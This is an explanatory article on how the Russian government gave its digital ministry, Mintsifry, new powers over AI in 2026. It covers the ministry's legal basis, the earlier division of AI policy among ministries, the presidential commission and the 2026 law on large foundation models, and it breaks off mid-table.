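# The Russian digital ministry's new powers over artificial intelligence

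## The ministry and how its powers are set

In November 2026 the Russian government gave its digital ministry, Mintsifry, a formal role in artificial intelligence (AI). At its session on Tuesday 3 November, the government was to consider adding the coordination of AI adoption to the ministry's functions, according to a press-service announcement that Interfax carried in *Правительство рассмотрит вопрос о наделении Минцифры координацией внедрения ИИ* (2026). The business daily Kommersant wrote of "detailed" coordination in *Правительство рассмотрит расширение полномочий Минцифры по координации ИИ* (2026). The government adopted the change as Resolution No. 1461. On 10 November the trade paper ComNews reported in *Минцифры получило новые полномочия в сфере ИИ* (2026) that the ministry had received a set of functions concerning large foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which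 developers build other software.

Resolution No. 1461 amends Resolution No. 418 of 2 June 2008, by which the government approved the Regulation on the ministry. The Regulation lists what Mintsifry may and must do. How much an amendment to it can change depends on the Regulation's rank among Russian legal acts and on the verbs in the list.

### The ministry

Mintsifry's full name is the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media. It took roughly its present shape on 12 May 2008, when President Dmitry Medvedev signed Decree No. 724, *Вопросы системы и структуры федеральных органов исполнительной власти* (2008), which turned the Ministry of Information Technologies and Communications into the Ministry of Communications and Mass Media. *Executive Control over Media Restructured* (Richter, 2008) highlights the change that mattered to broadcasters, the transfer of media policy,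 including policy on audiovisual media, from the culture ministry to the new ministry. A presidential decree of 15 May 2018 added "digital development" to the name.

Maksut Shadaev, who previously worked in information technology (IT) companies, has been minister since January 2020. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister who also runs the government's staff, ranks above him. AK&M's *Dmitry Grigorenko* (2026) lists the priorities for state digitalisation that Grigorenko set out for the year in March 2026, including electronic public services, the MAX messenger and GosTech, a shared platform for building state IT systems. That month he also became head of a new government subcommittee on AI, whose membership Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved on 6 March, according to KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee on the development and implementation* (2026). Another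 deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko, previously oversaw the digital field. The government's *Паспорт государственной программы (комплексной программы) Российской Федерации* for the "Information Society" programme lists him as curator and Shadaev as the responsible minister.

For most of its existence the ministry dealt with networks, post and media. Its planning document for 2024–2026, *Паспорт комплекса процессных мероприятий*, repeats the fields that the Regulation assigned to the ministry: IT, including the state's own information resources; telecommunications, including the radio spectrum; the post; broadcasting, the internet and the press; printing and publishing; personal data; and policy on protecting children from harmful information. AI is not listed as a separate field. It appears later in the document as a tool, in a service that uses computer vision to analyse feeds from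 regional surveillance cameras for public authorities, security agencies and emergency services.

Some of the older duties have since come to involve AI without any change to the Regulation. One is the register of Russian software, the official list of programs that count as domestic. On 12 November 2026, at a conference covered by CNews (2026), Shadaev promised no restrictions on registering products built with generative AI. About 90% of Russian software companies already used such tools actively, but the expected surge in applications had not occurred.

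### The Regulation and its place among legal acts

Every Russian federal ministry has a Regulation (*polozhenie*), which works as a charter. It names the ministry's field, lists its powers and describes what the minister decides. The ministry cannot write it alone. The president first decides which ministries exist and, broadly, what each is for, and the government then specifies their functions.

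In Decree No. 724 the president instructed the government to specify the functions of the reorganised bodies and to bring its own acts into line with the decree. Resolution No. 418 followed three weeks later. The president and government had followed the same sequence four years earlier. On 9 March 2004 a presidential decree set up three levels of federal bodies, with ministries directing the services and agencies beneath them, according to Garant's summary in *Monitoring of the Federal Legislation dated 10.03.2004* (2004). Within a month the government issued *Вопросы Министерства транспорта и связи Российской Федерации* (2004), a resolution defining the functions of what was then the transport and communications ministry.

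A federal law, which parliament passes and the president signs, outranks a presidential decree. A decree outranks a government resolution, which outranks a minister's order. A lower act may add detail to a higher one but may not contradict it. The government uses resolutions for general rules and directives for one-off decisions, such as approving the members of the AI subcommittee. Directives have the letter "r" after their number.

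The Regulation on the ministry therefore ranks above anything Shadaev can sign and below anything parliament or the president decides. A ministry spokeswoman told ComNews that Resolution No. 1461 was meant to align the Regulation with an AI law, No. 243-FZ, which had come into force during 2026.

A new function must be added to the Regulation because a Russian state body, unlike a private person, may do only what a legal act authorises. If a minister signs an order in a field that no higher act has assigned to the ministry, anyone the order burdens can challenge it in court on that ground.

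Mintsifry could arguably have done a good deal on AI without the amendment, because AI is information technology and the Regulation already covered IT policy. The ministry had already published a bill on AI regulation in March 2026, eight months before Resolution No. 1461. The express entry probably matters more in dealings with other ministries, some of which had AI work of their own. A Mintsifry official who asks another ministry for data or a change of plan can now cite a line in a government resolution.

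Amendments are also common. The government's *Положение о Министерстве транспорта Российской Федерации* (2004), the transport ministry's equivalent document, lists all the resolutions that have amended it, including eight in 2008 and eight in 2009. The significance of an amendment therefore depends mostly on the kind of power it adds.

### What a ministry can be allowed to do

Making policy means working out aims and drafting the laws and support programmes that would serve them. Until May 2026, deputy minister Sergei Kuchushev was in charge of drafting government policy on the IT industry and measures to support Russian IT companies, according to Interfax's *Russian Deputy Digital Minister Kuchushev resigns* (2026). Such proposals are not binding until parliament, the president or the government adopts them.

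Rule-making is different because the minister's own signature creates the obligation. On 16 June 2025 the ministry issued Order No. 533, *Порядок управления качеством государственных данных* (2025), which sets out how to manage the quality of state data on a shared federal platform. Its first paragraph gives its legal basis, an earlier government resolution that approved the platform's rules. Even a ministry with a general right to make rules in its field tends to need a specific legal basis like this for each order.

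A ministry may also have a say over documents that other bodies write. Russian officials call this *soglasovanie* (agreement or sign-off), and it can amount to a veto, or at least a long delay. Mintsifry itself sought this agreement in 2025 for its guidelines on how telecoms operators should classify their critical computer systems, *Методические указания по категорированию объектов критической информационной инфраструктуры* (2025). The title page has signature blocks for Mintsifry's deputy minister and the first deputy director of the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, the state's information-security regulator, who gave his agreement on 28 March. An earlier version of the AI amendments would have required draft federal laws and draft acts of the president and the government to pass through Mintsifry for sign-off, according to the CNews article *Минцифры получит полномочия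 координировать внедрение ИИ в России* (2026).

Coordination, the power in the headlines of 3 November, is the vaguest of these powers. A coordinator aligns the work of bodies that keep their own powers and budgets by collecting their plans, comparing their progress and taking disputes to someone senior. Grigorenko gave an example in June 2026, in remarks published by the Institute of the Information Society (Институт развития информационного общества, 2026). He said the government had set nearly 200 targets for AI adoption in 13 sectors, assigned them to 20 federal bodies, and was tracking progress in real time in a single federal information system. Mintsifry's earlier experience of coordination is with the regions, whose IT projects it helps to align.

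Decree No. 724 gives federal ministers command over the services and agencies under them. Ministers may give binding instructions to the heads of those bodies, suspend the bodies' decisions, and cancel them unless a federal law prescribes another procedure. Shadaev's coordinating role gives him no such powers over other ministers, such as the health minister. If a hospital AI project falls behind, he can ask for action, report the delay, and turn to Grigorenko or the full government. That may be enough if the deputy prime minister is interested, but it may have little effect if he is busy with something else.

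Methodological support, which sounds weaker still, consists of guidance, criteria and model documents for other public bodies. According to Mintsifry's list of its subordinate institutions' duties, one of them gives regional authorities methodological and technical help in coordinating their IT projects, including those that use federal subsidies. Guidance is not binding in the way an order is, but a regional official who hopes for next year's subsidy has a reason to follow it. Common criteria for buying software can also shape a market without being binding.

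The ministry sets policy, while a separate service under it handles inspections and fines. Medvedev made this division in 2008, when he gave supervision of the media, communications and IT to the service now called Roskomnadzor. Its inspectors work from federal statutes. Roskomnadzor's *Requirements for Regulated Entities* lists, among others, the 2008 law protecting businesses during state inspections, the Code of Administrative Offences and the 2003 law on communications. An amendment to a ministry's Regulation cannot add an offence to that Code. The government's November 2026 amendment to Resolution No. 418, whatever its wording, therefore could not by itself give anyone the power to fine an AI developer.

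### How a draft becomes a resolution

Mintsifry prepared the amendments itself, according to CNews. The ministry responsible for a field normally writes the first draft, even when the draft concerns its own powers. It has an interest in defining those powers broadly, but others can narrow the text at later stages.

The draft then goes up on the federal portal of draft legal acts, a public website where each draft has a number and a comment period. Mintsifry's AI amendments became public on 3 July 2026. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минцифры наделяется полномочиями по развитию искусственного интеллекта* (2026), the ministry's press service said at the time that the amendments would allow a single approach to AI in public administration and bring existing documents into line with legislation.

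During public discussion, companies, associations and private citizens can send in objections. The consultation on the March 2026 AI regulation bill was typical in length. The ministry took comments on the bill, project 166424 on the portal, from 18 March to 15 April, as Digital Policy Alert recorded in *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law* (2026). Comments oblige the ministry to do very little, though it may rework its text afterwards, as KKMP noted in *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).

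Objections from inside the state carry more weight. The drafting ministry sends the text to the other ministries whose fields it touches, and they either approve it or object. The two sides try to settle any objections before the draft goes further. Standing rules govern these exchanges. The transport ministry's rules of procedure, *Об утверждении Регламента Министерства транспорта Российской Федерации* (2020), are based on two government resolutions of 2005, one on dealings between federal bodies and one on their internal organisation. Most of the bargaining happens out of public view, so an outsider can compare the text before and after but can seldom tell which ministry asked for which cut.

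The next step is a government session. The government publishes some of the paperwork for these sessions. For its meeting of 29 January 2026, the government (2026) released an agenda, a file of materials and a list of participants. The AI item was on the agenda for 3 November, four months after the July draft, alongside routine business. Interfax lists a subsidy connected with cheap mortgages for IT workers, which was also Mintsifry's responsibility, and money to repair flood-damaged roads in Dagestan and Chechnya.

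The prime minister signs the amending resolution. The resolution of 16 March 2026, *О внесении изменений в некоторые акты Правительства Российской Федерации* (2026), has a date, a number, the formula "the Government of the Russian Federation resolves" and a first point approving the attached changes. The substance is in the attachment, which specifies which words to insert into which older act.

An act is then officially published and may take effect the same day, as Medvedev's 2008 decree did. The government can also set a later date. Mishustin's directive of 8 October 2025, *Распоряжение от 8 октября 2025 г. № 2814-р* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026.

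## Who ran AI policy before the change

Until 2026 no Russian legal act named a single regulator for AI. SecurityLab's *Минцифры готовят роль главного регулятора ИИ в России* (2026), which retells reporting by the business outlet RBC, lists four federal bodies that shared responsibility for AI with Mintsifry: the Ministry of Economic Development, the Ministry of Science and Higher Education, the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the information-security regulator FSTEC, whose agreement Mintsifry had sought for its telecoms guidelines in 2025. The economy ministry had the largest share and led AI policy for about five years.

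### The economy ministry in the lead

President Vladimir Putin approved a national AI strategy on 10 October 2019. In slides for an expert panel that month, Oksana Tarasenko (2019), a deputy economy minister, charted how the state was managing AI. The chart shows a subcommittee on AI under Maxim Oreshkin, then economy minister, and Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that had become a technology company. Maxim Reshetnikov replaced Oreshkin as economy minister in January 2020 and also took over his role on the subcommittee. CSET's *Development of artificial intelligence*, a Georgetown University research centre's summary of an economy ministry notice, describes the ministry as the government's main AI policymaking body. The ministry's plans included finding money, datasets and hardware for AI, developing new ways to regulate it, and attracting foreign capital and knowledge.

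The main regulatory document of those years was the *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники до 2024 года* (2020), a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024. The economy ministry helped to prepare it, and Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved it on 19 August 2020 by Directive No. 2129-r. The concept noted that Russia had no special legislation on AI and favoured adding little. It did not treat the mere use of an AI system as a reason for restrictions, which it reserved for cases with a high risk of harm to people, society or the state.

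Most of the tasks in the Concept were therefore about removing obstacles. It called for easier access to state data for developers and for "regulatory sandboxes", temporary legal regimes in which companies could try out medical robots or AI in transport without meeting every existing rule. It also called for work on who should pay when a highly autonomous system does damage, though it said the technology of the time required no fundamental change in liability law. The Concept left some of the most disputed questions for later discussion.

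The directive that approved the Concept required federal bodies and the state space corporation Roscosmos to follow the Concept when they made policy and rules in their own fields. Interested parties had three months to send the economy ministry their proposals for carrying it out. The health ministry thus kept the rules on medical AI, and the transport ministry kept those on vehicles. The economy ministry gathered the proposals, but the directive gave it no right to rewrite another ministry's rules.

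The economy ministry had more leverage over the spending programme. On 27 August 2020 the presidium of the government's commission on digital development approved the *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020). A "passport" is the planning document that sets a state project's managers, targets and deadlines. The project ran from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2024, within the national programme "Digital Economy". Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko was its curator. Everyone in charge below him came from the economy ministry. Tarasenko was head of the project, and the director of the ministry's innovation department was its administrator.

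The planners promised grants to 569 small companies by 2024 and support for six research centres a year. They aimed to increase the number of AI specialists trained annually from 650 in 2019 to 4,241 in 2024. By 2022, every federal executive body was to be introducing AI under its own digital transformation programme, up from none in 2019.

The planners relied on reports to keep other ministries to these targets. Each year the science ministry had to report to the government on progress in AI research and university teaching, and the Ministry of Education had to do the same for schools. Both had to agree their reports with the economy ministry before sending them. This gave the economy ministry a modest but useful power, because a ministry that had missed its targets could not easily report success if the economy ministry objected.

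The economy ministry also oversaw the roadmaps for what Russian officials call "end-to-end" digital technologies, meaning those, like AI, with uses in many industries.

### Education and security

The Russian Ministry of Science and Higher Education was responsible for the educational standards in IT and AI, which set what a degree course must contain. Within the federal project, it also had to raise the number of research publications. In *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, the ministry reported 165 articles in leading journals for 2024, against a plan of 90. The figure does not measure adoption, the part of AI policy that later troubled Putin.

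FSTEC and the FSB dealt with AI where it affected critical information infrastructure, the computer systems on which power supply, transport, banking, health care and similar sectors depend. A grid operator that wants to use a model to help balance its network has to meet their security requirements, whatever the civilian ministries think of the plan. The federal project also assigned related research to the Academy of Cryptography, a state research body, which was to carry out one study in 2021 and five in each of the next three years, and to develop information-security requirements for AI in state information systems.

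The president directs the FSB himself, and FSTEC comes under the defence ministry, so no civilian minister can instruct either agency. The government could not change that by amending the Regulation on Mintsifry.

Mintsifry's role in AI policy came from the systems it ran. It operated GosTech and the information platform of the National Data Management System, through which state bodies exchange data. SecurityLab describes its functions there as coordinating. They gave the ministry some practical influence, since an agency that wanted to run an AI service on GosTech had to deal with it as the platform's operator, but no say over AI that agencies built elsewhere.

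### What it meant to be responsible for a "high-technology direction"

According to SecurityLab, the government made Mintsifry responsible for AI in 2022 as a "high-technology direction" (*vysokotekhnologichnoe napravlenie*). The term comes from a scheme for developing selected technologies jointly with large companies. The government signs an agreement of intent with a business for each technology, and officials oversee the government's side. Interfax's *Russian Deputy PM Manturov to oversee matters to develop individual high-tech areas* (2024) lists other technologies in the scheme, including quantum computing, mobile networks, new materials and space systems. These agreements probably explain why the head of a bank co-chaired the subcommittee on AI.

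The ministry responsible for a direction works with the companies on a plan, follows the projects and answers to a deputy prime minister for the results. For AI, that deputy prime minister has been Grigorenko since December 2024, with First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov coordinating the whole list.

The government made the designation by directive and did not change the list of functions in the Regulation on the ministry. Mintsifry could therefore discuss with developers what they would build and when. The designation did not authorize it to set testing rules for diagnostic software in hospitals or tell banks how to check a model that scores loan applicants, because those would be general rules binding people outside the scheme.

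The date of 2022 is doubtful, however, because Mintsifry appears to have received this responsibility only in 2024. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) reports that the National Center for Artificial Intelligence Development, an expert body under the government, announced on 1 August 2024 that Mishustin had signed an order transferring responsibility for the same direction from the economy ministry to Mintsifry, effective 1 September 2024.

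Most likely, the 2022 order contains the list of responsible ministries and the 2024 order changed the entry for AI. Russian legal databases show an amended act under its original date, so the 2022 order would now name Mintsifry. A 2023 order on AI grants also supports this explanation. In it, the Russian government (2023) told the state fund for small technology companies to report to the government and the economy ministry on its share of the money by 30 March 2024. Mintsifry was to supervise the spending of another share. The economy ministry evidently still had a leading role in 2023, though Mintsifry was already involved.

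The government's rules of procedure also required other ministries to send Mintsifry any draft legal act that concerned the development or use of AI. If the transport ministry was writing rules for driverless lorries, for example, it had to send the text to Mintsifry, whose lawyers could point out that it defined AI differently from another act. SecurityLab calls the procedure technical. Mintsifry learned early what other ministries were planning and could comment, but the rule did not require them to obtain its consent. The July 2026 draft would have required its sign-off.

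### When the work moved to Mintsifry

SecurityLab reports that the transfer of AI regulation began in 2024, when Mintsifry took over management of the federal project "Artificial Intelligence" from the economy ministry. It also gives a later date from RBC's unnamed source, who said a significant part of the AI work moved only "several months" before July 2026.

Official material supports the earlier date for the project. The order on the high-technology direction took effect in September 2024. The *National strategy* page of Russia's national AI portal lists Grigorenko as the project's curator in place of Chernyshenko, and Grigory Borisenko as its manager in place of Tarasenko. That copy of the page is undated, but it advertises an AI ethics forum for 9 October 2024.

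The timing was convenient for a handover because the federal project on AI and the Concept were both originally due to end with 2024. In 2025 the government started a new national project, "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of Government", and the federal project continued as part of it.

It is harder to establish which work moved in 2026, because RBC's source named no order and did not list the duties transferred. Besides running the federal project, the economy ministry had received other ministries' ideas on regulation, and an order about a technology programme would not automatically have moved that work or its staff. The best candidate for the later transfer is the drafting of AI legislation. Mintsifry prepared both the March 2026 bill on AI regulation and the bill on support for AI that reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, at the end of June.

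On this reading both dates are right, because Mintsifry received formal responsibility for the AI programme in September 2024 and took over much of the remaining work in the first half of 2026. There is good evidence for the first step. The evidence for the second is one anonymous source and the timing, which fits a reorganisation above the ministries that Putin set off in November 2025.

### Putin's instruction to create a headquarters

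The government set up an earlier AI headquarters by an instruction of 21 July 2023, according to the page *Operational headquarters* on Russia's national AI portal. Its job was to speed up work on the president's AI orders and check that they were carried out. Its members were the heads of digital transformation in the federal bodies, together with people from business and universities. According to the portal, it helped update the national strategy, choose a second group of research centres and calculate an "Intellectual Maturity Index" for the first time. This was mostly expert work. The heads of digital transformation are typically deputy ministers, who have little power to commit a reluctant minister.

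The National Center for Artificial Intelligence Development provided expert support. The portal's page on the centre lists its tasks as training, help with regulation, maintaining the portal and an index of how ready different industries were for AI. The 2020 passport had assigned several of the same tasks to a "centre of expertise" that reported to the economy ministry.

In June 2025 Grigorenko's office announced another centre. Interfax's *Russia setting up Artificial Intelligence Development Center* (2025) reported that the government was creating it as a federal project office based on its existing Analytical Center, and that Grigorenko would oversee it. The new centre was to identify AI systems that already worked well and safely and help others copy them. It was also to coordinate agencies, regions and businesses, give them methodological support, and work on AI security regulation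 and international cooperation. By then each federal body and each region had its own digital transformation programme with tasks for AI, and Grigorenko's office said someone had to synchronise them.

Putin judged this insufficient within half a year. On 19 November 2025, at AI Journey, an annual conference in Moscow, he instructed the government and the Presidential Administration, his own staff, to create a headquarters to lead the AI industry. According to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), his reason was that the government's existing analytical centre, formally under Mintsifry, lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry. He wanted a body that could set tasks, get them done and check the results.

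He most likely meant the centre announced in June. His word "formally" would fit a body that belonged to the ministry on paper but was supervised by a deputy prime minister. In Russian political usage, "administrative resources" mainly means the power to make other officials act, rather than money or staff. An analytical centre can write a model plan for AI in clinics, but its director cannot summon the health minister if nobody follows it.

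In the speech, Putin also described a role for the headquarters that extended beyond Mintsifry's remit, which does not include nuclear power or intelligence. Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, reports for Reuters that Putin wanted the headquarters to concentrate on data centres across the country and on nearby energy sources, such as small nuclear power stations. He called dependence on foreign language models unacceptable and said only Russian models should serve national security and intelligence work, but he also warned against excessive regulation.

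Putin also told the government, its ministries and other agencies to supply full information in March 2026 on the use of AI in the economy, the social sector and the regions. The speed of adoption was to become the most important indicator in the yearly rating of the regions' digital transformation. He asked for a national plan for generative AI as well. The written instructions, numbered Pr-22, followed on 3 January 2026, according to a presentation hosted by ib-bank.ru.

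### The presidential commission

The headquarters was a commission under the president. Putin's aide Alexei Dyumin announced it on 6 February 2026 at a meeting on AI in the Moscow Region (Institute of the Information Society [IIS], 2026). Putin signed the decree that month, and news agencies reported it on 26 February. The commission's stated purpose is to make state policy on the development and introduction of AI more effective (TASS, *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*).

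The commission coordinates federal bodies, the Bank of Russia, regional authorities and other organisations that work on AI. It is also tasked with developing measures for Russia's technological leadership, covering foundation models, computing capacity, electronic components and the electricity supply for data centres. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) also lists analysing "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinating measures against them among the commission's tasks.

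Grigorenko and Oreshkin are its co-chairs. Oreshkin, who had shared the AI subcommittee with Gref in 2019, is now the president's deputy chief of staff. The other members include Gref, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, FSB director Alexander Bortnikov, Finance Minister Anton Siluanov, Reshetnikov, Dyumin and the former Yandex executive Tigran Khudaverdyan. Shadaev is also a member but does not lead the body. It has the administrative resources that the analytical centre lacked, because its members include the people who control the budget, the security services and the country's largest AI developer.

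By April reporters were treating the commission as the headquarters Putin had asked for. www1.ru (2026) described it as a "headquarters" in its report on a Kremlin meeting on AI and defence, where Putin called for domestic products that were as sovereign as possible. The outlet also reported that agencies would have to demonstrate their algorithms publicly instead of submitting paper reports.

### The AI subcommittee and the three tiers

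The government created its own counterpart to the commission a few days after the decree became public. On 6 March 2026 Mishustin signed Directive No. 435-r, which approved the membership of the Subcommittee on the Development and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies, headed by Grigorenko. KKMP lists eight ministers among the members: Shadaev, Reshetnikov, and the ministers for industry and trade, education, agriculture, health, science and higher education, and energy. The other members include Andrei Vorobyov, the governor of the Moscow Region, and representatives of the finance, justice and defence ministries, the FSB and the Moscow city government.

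The subcommittee's tasks are more practical than the commission's. It coordinates the adoption of AI in the economy, the social sector and public administration, chooses which areas should come first, and aligns the work of the federal agencies. It also develops criteria for Russian AI models, plans for data centres and specific state support measures for the industry. KKMP calls it an "internal government headquarters", in contrast to the "unified headquarters" under the president.

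Below the federal level, Putin's decree ordered regional leaders to set up similar interdepartmental commissions by 1 June 2026. The commissions coordinate AI within their regions and collect proposals to send to the federal level. The regions also have a channel to the federal government through the State Council, which advises the president and includes the governors. Vorobyov chairs its commission on the data economy, and Grigorenko described that commission as a platform for pooling the regions' experience, according to Business Magazine's *Russian regions to increase exchange of AI implementation experience* (2026).

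At the February meeting, Governor Vorobyov proposed a register of effective AI products for each area, such as health care or housing. Regions would then have to introduce the listed products. He also wanted a clear statement of where officials may use open-source models and where they must use sovereign ones. Many regions were renting space in data centres, and a proposal for federal co-financing was under discussion.

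The president stands above the government, and his commission can bring in the FSB, the defence ministry and the Bank of Russia, which do not take instructions from the subcommittee. Within the government, Mishustin ranks first on AI and Grigorenko second. Grigorenko connects the tiers because he co-chairs the commission, heads the subcommittee and oversees both the AI Development Center and the high-technology direction. The ministers below him are formally equal. Governors answer to the president and their own voters, not to the minister for digital development.

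Shadaev can take a dispute with the health minister, Mikhail Murashko, to the subcommittee, which Grigorenko chairs and both men belong to. If the dispute is with the FSB, even Grigorenko may need the presidential commission to settle it, and the FSB's director is also a member of that commission.

This leaves a coordinating ministry with the work between meetings, since a committee of ministers does not itself write criteria for Russian models or check that different sectors use the same definitions. Mintsifry is the obvious candidate because it manages the federal project and had already begun drafting the legislation. The work can bring considerable influence, as whoever writes the first version of a criterion often determines most of the final one. But the AI Development Center has a very similar formal task, including coordinating agencies and giving them methodological support, and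 no document published that spring clearly separated their roles.

At least one plan involving AI went to a ministry other than Mintsifry. On 16 March 2026, ten days after Mishustin approved the subcommittee's members, the government published a roadmap for supercomputers, high-performance computing and AI algorithms. *Mishustin approved a roadmap for supercomputers* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that the science ministry coordinates the roadmap, including common requirements for supercomputer centres and rules on who may use them. Mintsifry is one of the participants, along with the health, transport, labour and industry ministries, the state corporations Rosatom and Rostec, and Moscow State University.

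## The July 2026 AI law and what it leaves to the government

In March and April 2026, Mintsifry consulted on a bill that would have regulated every kind of AI. On 26 July Putin signed a much narrower act, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Russian Federation", which covers only large foundation models. Parliament left most of the rules on these models to subordinate acts, the government resolutions and ministry orders that fill in the details of a federal law. The need to draft those acts and run the procedures they set up is the main legal reason for giving the ministry new functions.

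### The March bill and its critics

The March bill dealt with "the foundations of state regulation" of AI. According to BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), it covered the full cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems in Russia. Mintsifry divided participants into model developers, system operators, service owners and users, and gave each group its own duties. KKMP explained that a company using someone else's model with its own prompts or interface would be an operator, and would also be a service owner if it opened the result to outside users. An online shop with a chatbot built on another company's model could therefore have had both sets of duties.

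Businesses objected most sharply to the conditions for domestic models. Developers would have had to train sovereign and national models only on data of Russian origin, and only Russian citizens could have created them. SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026) lists among the opponents the oil company Rosneft, the grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon, the online retailer Wildberries, the advertising group Russ, and industry associations. They warned that the rules would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20–40% and double the time needed to bring products to market.

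Those figures are probably too high, because they came from companies that would have had to pay. The companies' reasons are more convincing. They pointed out that all Russian systems use foreign components and open datasets, and that there is too little openly available Russian text to train on. The companies SecurityLab names are also better known for using AI than for developing large models, and they were worried about what they would be allowed to buy.

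Lawyers also criticized the bill. The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which reviews bills that affect the Civil Code, found that some provisions contradicted the Code and undermined the foundations of copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Supporters of strict conditions cited security and independence. If a tax office depends on a foreign model, the supplier may be able to withdraw it, and Russian officials may be unable to inspect its training. Both sides could cite Putin's speech of November 2025, in which he warned against foreign models and excessive regulation.

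### What the June rewrite removed

The government's commission on legislative activity was due to consider the bill on 22 June. By then, the drafters had cut it from 21 articles to 13, replaced "state regulation" in the title with "support", and narrowed its subject from AI in general to large foundation models. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) advises businesses that the law now applies to those who develop or operate such models, not to every company that uses AI for individual functions.

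The drafters also dropped the category of "trusted models", which had apparently marked models that the state would accept for sensitive uses. The sovereign and national statuses now serve that purpose. The drafters removed the nationality and data-origin conditions that the companies had attacked and, as Denuo notes, a ban on cross-border AI solutions.

The AI law also omits the original bill's rules on copyright in AI-generated works, and it has only a general article on liability. The original bill had divided liability among the participants in detail. That might have helped a patient harmed by a faulty diagnosis, who would have known whether to sue the developer or the clinic. But the Civil Code already has general rules on compensation for harm, and a separate set for AI could easily have conflicted with them.

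Mandatory labelling of AI-generated content was also dropped, along with support measures for data centres. Labelling would have helped viewers recognise fake videos, but it would also have applied to ordinary advertisers who use image generators.

Some of the matters the government removed may come back, since nothing prevents it from sending parliament a second bill on them. On 17 July the law firm Firm.One, in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), still listed the March bill among the federal laws in preparation, as an example of work on the safe use of AI systems. CNews, by contrast, treats the two texts as one document that Mintsifry drafted and the government approved after serious reworking. Most of the lawyers' commentaries take the same view as CNews, and the sequence of drafts supports it.

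### Two days in the State Duma

The government introduced the bill on 25 June. The State Duma passed it at first reading on 7 July and at second and third readings the next day. RAPSI's *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026) reports that deputies changed the text substantially between the first and second readings. They removed private individuals from the definition of a developer, so that only companies and registered sole traders count. They also rewrote the provisions on labelling and training data.

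The responsible committee had suggested clarifying the bill's title and the threshold of 1 billion parameters, but neither was changed. Deputies rejected a Communist Party proposal to make labelling compulsory and let the government decide how it should work. A New People party amendment on authorship of AI-generated results also failed. The Duma also voted down proposals for a simpler route to national status for small and medium-sized businesses, and for state cloud platforms and data centres where developers could train such models.

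The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, argued that leaving the specific rules to subordinate acts would save time. *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации»* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum LINUX.ORG.RU, quotes his argument from Rossiyskaya Gazeta. It also relays the opposite view of an expert named Batulin, who told the news site Hi-Tech Mail that the danger lay in the acts that would follow the law, because a large number of them could overwhelm small developers that lack the staff to comply.

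Both men have a point. The government can amend a resolution without going back to parliament, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But a small company has to decide what to build before it knows the rules, and the government may then change them.

The Federation Council, the upper house, approved the law on 17 July (Interfax, *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). Putin signed it and it was officially published on 26 July, a month and a day after the government introduced the bill.

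Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko, who oversaw the bill, gave two reasons for it. He said it was important to identify Russian AI so that the state could support it and encourage its use in critical fields, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). He also presented the law as protection against deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of people, in remarks Rossiyskaya Gazeta published on the day of the Duma vote. The adopted text supports the first reason much better than the second. Labeling is voluntary, so a fraudster who fakes a voice will not label it, and Grigorenko said officials were still working on measures against deepfake fraud.

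### Which models the law covers

The AI law defines a large foundation model as a computer program, or part of one, that meets several conditions together:

- It performs intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above that of a human.
- It uses algorithms and has learned from datasets to find patterns, provide information, make decisions or predict results, for goals that a person has set.
- Developers can use it as a basis for creating and improving various kinds of software.
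- It has at least 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model acquires in training.
- It serves for a large number of different tasks.

GigaChat, a model from the bank Sber, meets them all. It answers questions and writes text on almost any subject, developers can build other products on it, and it is well above the size threshold. Firm.One cites it as an example, along with YandexGPT, ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

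The law's definition of a large foundation model does not depend on the developer's nationality. It covers the model behind ChatGPT, though not the service itself, even though the model's American developer cannot obtain sovereign or national status. OpenAI does not publish the size of its leading models, so a Russian official could not verify the parameter count from outside, but nobody seriously doubts that it exceeds a billion.

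The LINUX.ORG.RU post uses Qwen2-0.5B, a small Chinese language model, as an example of what falls outside the law. The model has about half a billion parameters, too few to meet the size condition. Developers can use it for many tasks and build software on it, and whether its answers reach a human level is debatable, but the law covers only models that meet every condition.

A program can also fail to qualify because it is too specialised. Denuo gives a website's recommendation system as an example, and also excludes conventional machine learning and computer vision. Under the law's wording, even a recommendation system with several billion parameters would not qualify if it only made recommendations.

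According to Denuo, the foundation models that businesses use have 3 billion parameters or more, so the threshold covers practically all of them. Parameter count is a poor measure of danger. The law covers a 2-billion-parameter model that writes dialogue for a game, but not a small program that reads X-rays and can miss a tumour. The government's 2020 Concept had tied restrictions to the risk of harm instead.

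### Sovereign and national models

The two domestic categories have several conditions in common. They differ mainly in how much of the work the developer must do itself.

| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Russian public bodies, or Russian citizens with no other citizenship, have more than half the votes in the developer, directly or through other companies | The same |
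| Data centres | Requests and data stay in data centres in Russia that belong to Russian companies | The same |
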